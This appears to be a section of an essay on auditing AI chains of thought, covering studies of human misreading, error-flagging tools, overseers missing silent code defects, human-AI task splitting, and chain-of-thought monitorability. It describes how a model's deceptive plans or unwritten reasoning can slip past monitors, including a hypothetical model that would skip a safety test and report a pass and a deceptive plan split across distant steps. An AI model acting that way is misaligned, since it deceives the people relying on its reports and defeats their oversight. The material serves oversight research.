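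A larger study with the same four-option format had the opposite result. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one sentence at a time from chains of thought that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems, then had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. They then asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier sentences had influenced a given one.

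The participants were right 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody got more than half of the 50 questions right. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a background in science or experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same option, that option was right only about 40% of the time. Many readers can therefore agree about how a model got from one sentence to the next and still be wrong.

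One of their questions, about a man named James who runs 60-metre sprints, suggests why. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the earlier sentence that matters is the model's statement that it should break the problem down step by step. Without that statement, the model writes a plan for what to find first instead of restating the distance. Most people would look for an earlier sentence that gives the distance. One of the options does, but removing it makes no difference because the problem also gives the distance.

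Readers who pick the sentence with the distance have found a good premise, as a judge of validity should, and are wrong only about what caused the model to write the next sentence. The test also counts changes that hardly matter, because a model that restates the facts in another order may still solve the problem in the same way. The 29% figure means that readers shouldn't treat the logical order of a chain as a record of cause and effect, but it doesn't mean that they can't follow the mathematics or would miss a decisive wrong turn.

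### Tools for reading a chain

Chen and colleagues built a tool called ReasonDiag that might make chains of thought easier to audit. It sorts sentences by their role, links each checkable claim to its premises, and marks suspected errors in red, along with the later steps that depend on them. It looks for factual errors by searching the web and for logical errors by translating steps into a form that a logic solver can check.

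The tool found 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked in the 13 chains, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. A simple prompt to GPT-5 found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the steps it flagged were wrong. The false alarms are partly deliberate, because the researchers preferred giving users extra steps to check over missing errors. The solver flags a step for any small unstated assumption, and the tool marks a claim as a factual error if its sources conflict or if it finds none.

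Sixteen people tried the tool and gave it high ratings, including an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Nobody did the same tasks with plain text for comparison, so the study shows that users liked the tool but doesn't show whether it helped them find more errors.

The individual cases are more informative. One participant, a mathematics undergraduate, started from a wrong final answer and followed the red links back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. She also noticed errors with no red links to later steps, because the model had corrected them.

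Another participant examined a chain of thought about baseball statistics. The model marked some figures as uncertain when it first recalled them, but later repeated them as established facts without new evidence. It also collected statistics about a player named Roy White, but dropped that line of thought without comparing him with the other players. A judge who saw only a late step couldn't know that one of its premises had started as a guess, or that the model had left a relevant comparison unfinished.

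### Overseers who check the wrong thing

Even when people check an AI system's finished work instead of its reasoning, they often miss errors that nothing points out. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the researchers had planted a *silent defect*, an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 missed cases with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence at least 4 out of 5.

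In 65 of the 71 cases, the agents did some checking beyond the automatic checks, but much of it couldn't have revealed the problem. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The published counts show where the 43 missed defects got past people:

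| What happened | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| No checking beyond the automatic checks | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| A check for a specific problem, but not the right one | 5 |
| Saw evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, then, the participant never saw any evidence of the defect. Dividing up the work could help, because whoever divides it decides what each judge must check. A judge whose whole task is to find out whether refunds reduce the balance would find it hard to overlook the refunds. But somebody still has to think of that question, and judges can misread the evidence in front of them. The participants could also run the code they were checking, and an argument about trams doesn't allow such a direct test.

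### Dividing the checks between people and models

If people and models make different mistakes, an overseer could give each the checks they do best. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this with more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The questions covered general knowledge, long texts, fact-finding and detecting deception. The simplest system used the model's answer but could switch to the people's answer when the model was unsure.

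The best version was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone and 49.9% for a majority vote of the people. The gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four of the 952 test questions and could easily be chance. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even assigning every question perfectly to the model or the people would have brought the total to roughly 78%. The system couldn't get near that because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong.

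Xu and colleagues also had the model split each of the hardest questions into about nine smaller ones and send people the ones it was least sure of, a method close to factored cognition. The results depended heavily on the task. People's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on fact-finding, but fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions. There were few questions, so the exact sizes of these changes mean little.

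Detection of deception did not improve, because the model split each conversation by its subject. For a conversation about gardening, it wrote subquestions about gardening and none about whether the AI system was behaving suspiciously. Everyone could have answered their subquestion correctly without anyone considering what the overseer wanted to know. The same problem could arise when people audit a chain of thought in pieces.

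Showing people the model's opinion wasn't a good way to help them catch its mistakes. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5 points on questions it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. An overseer who uses people to catch a model's mistakes should therefore collect their verdicts before showing them the model's.

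### The case for monitoring chains of thought

Many AI safety researchers want to read chains of thought for a different purpose, to catch a model that is about to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that AI systems that "think" in human language offer a unique opportunity, because overseers can look for the intent to misbehave in the text. They say that monitoring, like every other known way of overseeing AI, is imperfect and should be used alongside other methods. They also warn that the opportunity may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

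The evidence that people misread chains weakens this proposal less than it may seem to. If a model writes that it will skip a safety test and report a pass, a monitor can flag the plan without knowing which earlier sentence led to it. Du and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues on why such plans might appear in the text. A chain tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and a complicated scheme may be too hard to carry out without writing some of it down.

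In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) suggest why monitoring works in some settings and fails in others. Training shapes the chain of thought to help the model produce a good output, but a monitor uses the same text to predict something else, such as whether the output is harmful. This works if the text that helped the model also contains what the monitor needs. If training rewards short chains, for instance, the model may drop details that only the monitor needs. The researchers could restore much of the lost information with further training.

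Finding a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought is strong evidence of misbehaviour, but finding no such plan may be very weak evidence that the model behaved well. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs, and the chain reveals this in 60% of those cases, with no false alarms. A clean chain then lowers the probability of misbehaviour from 1% to about 0.4%. If the chain reveals misbehaviour in only 10% of those cases, a clean chain lowers the probability only to about 0.9%.

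Recent evaluations suggest that chains of thought are becoming less revealing. However, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that models were poor at controlling their written reasoning on request. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't control its chain of thought will have trouble hiding things from a monitor.

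By November OpenAI was less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect signs of how easy a model is to monitor. One is how well it can reason without writing anything down, which improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text and with some changes to their design. The other is how well it can control what it writes, which can increase with reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

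The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, came to a similar view. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. AISI had said in May that this was likely. According to the accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), some are weakening faster than expected.

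If a model does part of its reasoning without writing it down, judges can check every written step and still miss that part. In September, in a public dispute over OpenAI's Astra, safety researchers said the model did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written Korbak et al. (2025), which asked developers to report such changes.

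### Which audits can be split into steps

Isolated judges are well suited to questions about a single inference, but many questions about a chain of thought concern how its parts fit together. Others are about the model, and no reader can answer them from the text:

| Question | What someone needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this calculation right? | The step |
| Does this claim follow? | The step and its premises |
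| Is this fact true? | The claim and an outside source |
| Does this error affect the answer? | The links between all the steps |
| Did a guess turn into a fact? | Every place where the claim appears |
| Did the model drop relevant evidence? | The whole chain |
| Is the model planning to deceive someone? | The whole chain and the model's actions |
| Did this step, or a remark in the prompt, change the answer? | Reruns of the model with and without it |

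A plan to deceive is especially hard to find when each judge sees only one step. Suppose the model writes early in its chain of thought that the official will probably read only the summary, and much later that it will put the worst forecast for Line A in an appendix. Either sentence could come from a helpful assistant, so a judge who saw only one would have no reason to object, though a reader who saw both might well be alarmed.

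The weakest-link rule also needs adjusting for chains of thought. If the model makes a mistake in one step and corrects it in the next, the rule will reject the chain for an error that no longer matters. An overseer could instead start from the final answer, follow the links backwards, and send judges only the steps that the answer still depends on. Someone who reads the whole chain should check the abandoned parts, which may contain evidence that the model ignored, as in the case of Roy White.

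Our official may not be able to check the model's chain of thought at all. Chen and colleagues point out that popular products such as ChatGPT often summarise or hide the model's intermediate steps. Judges can still check the argument in the published answer, and the official can still test whether a remark in the prompt changes the recommendation. But rerunning the model from the middle of its chain requires access to that chain, which for many commercial systems only the developer has.
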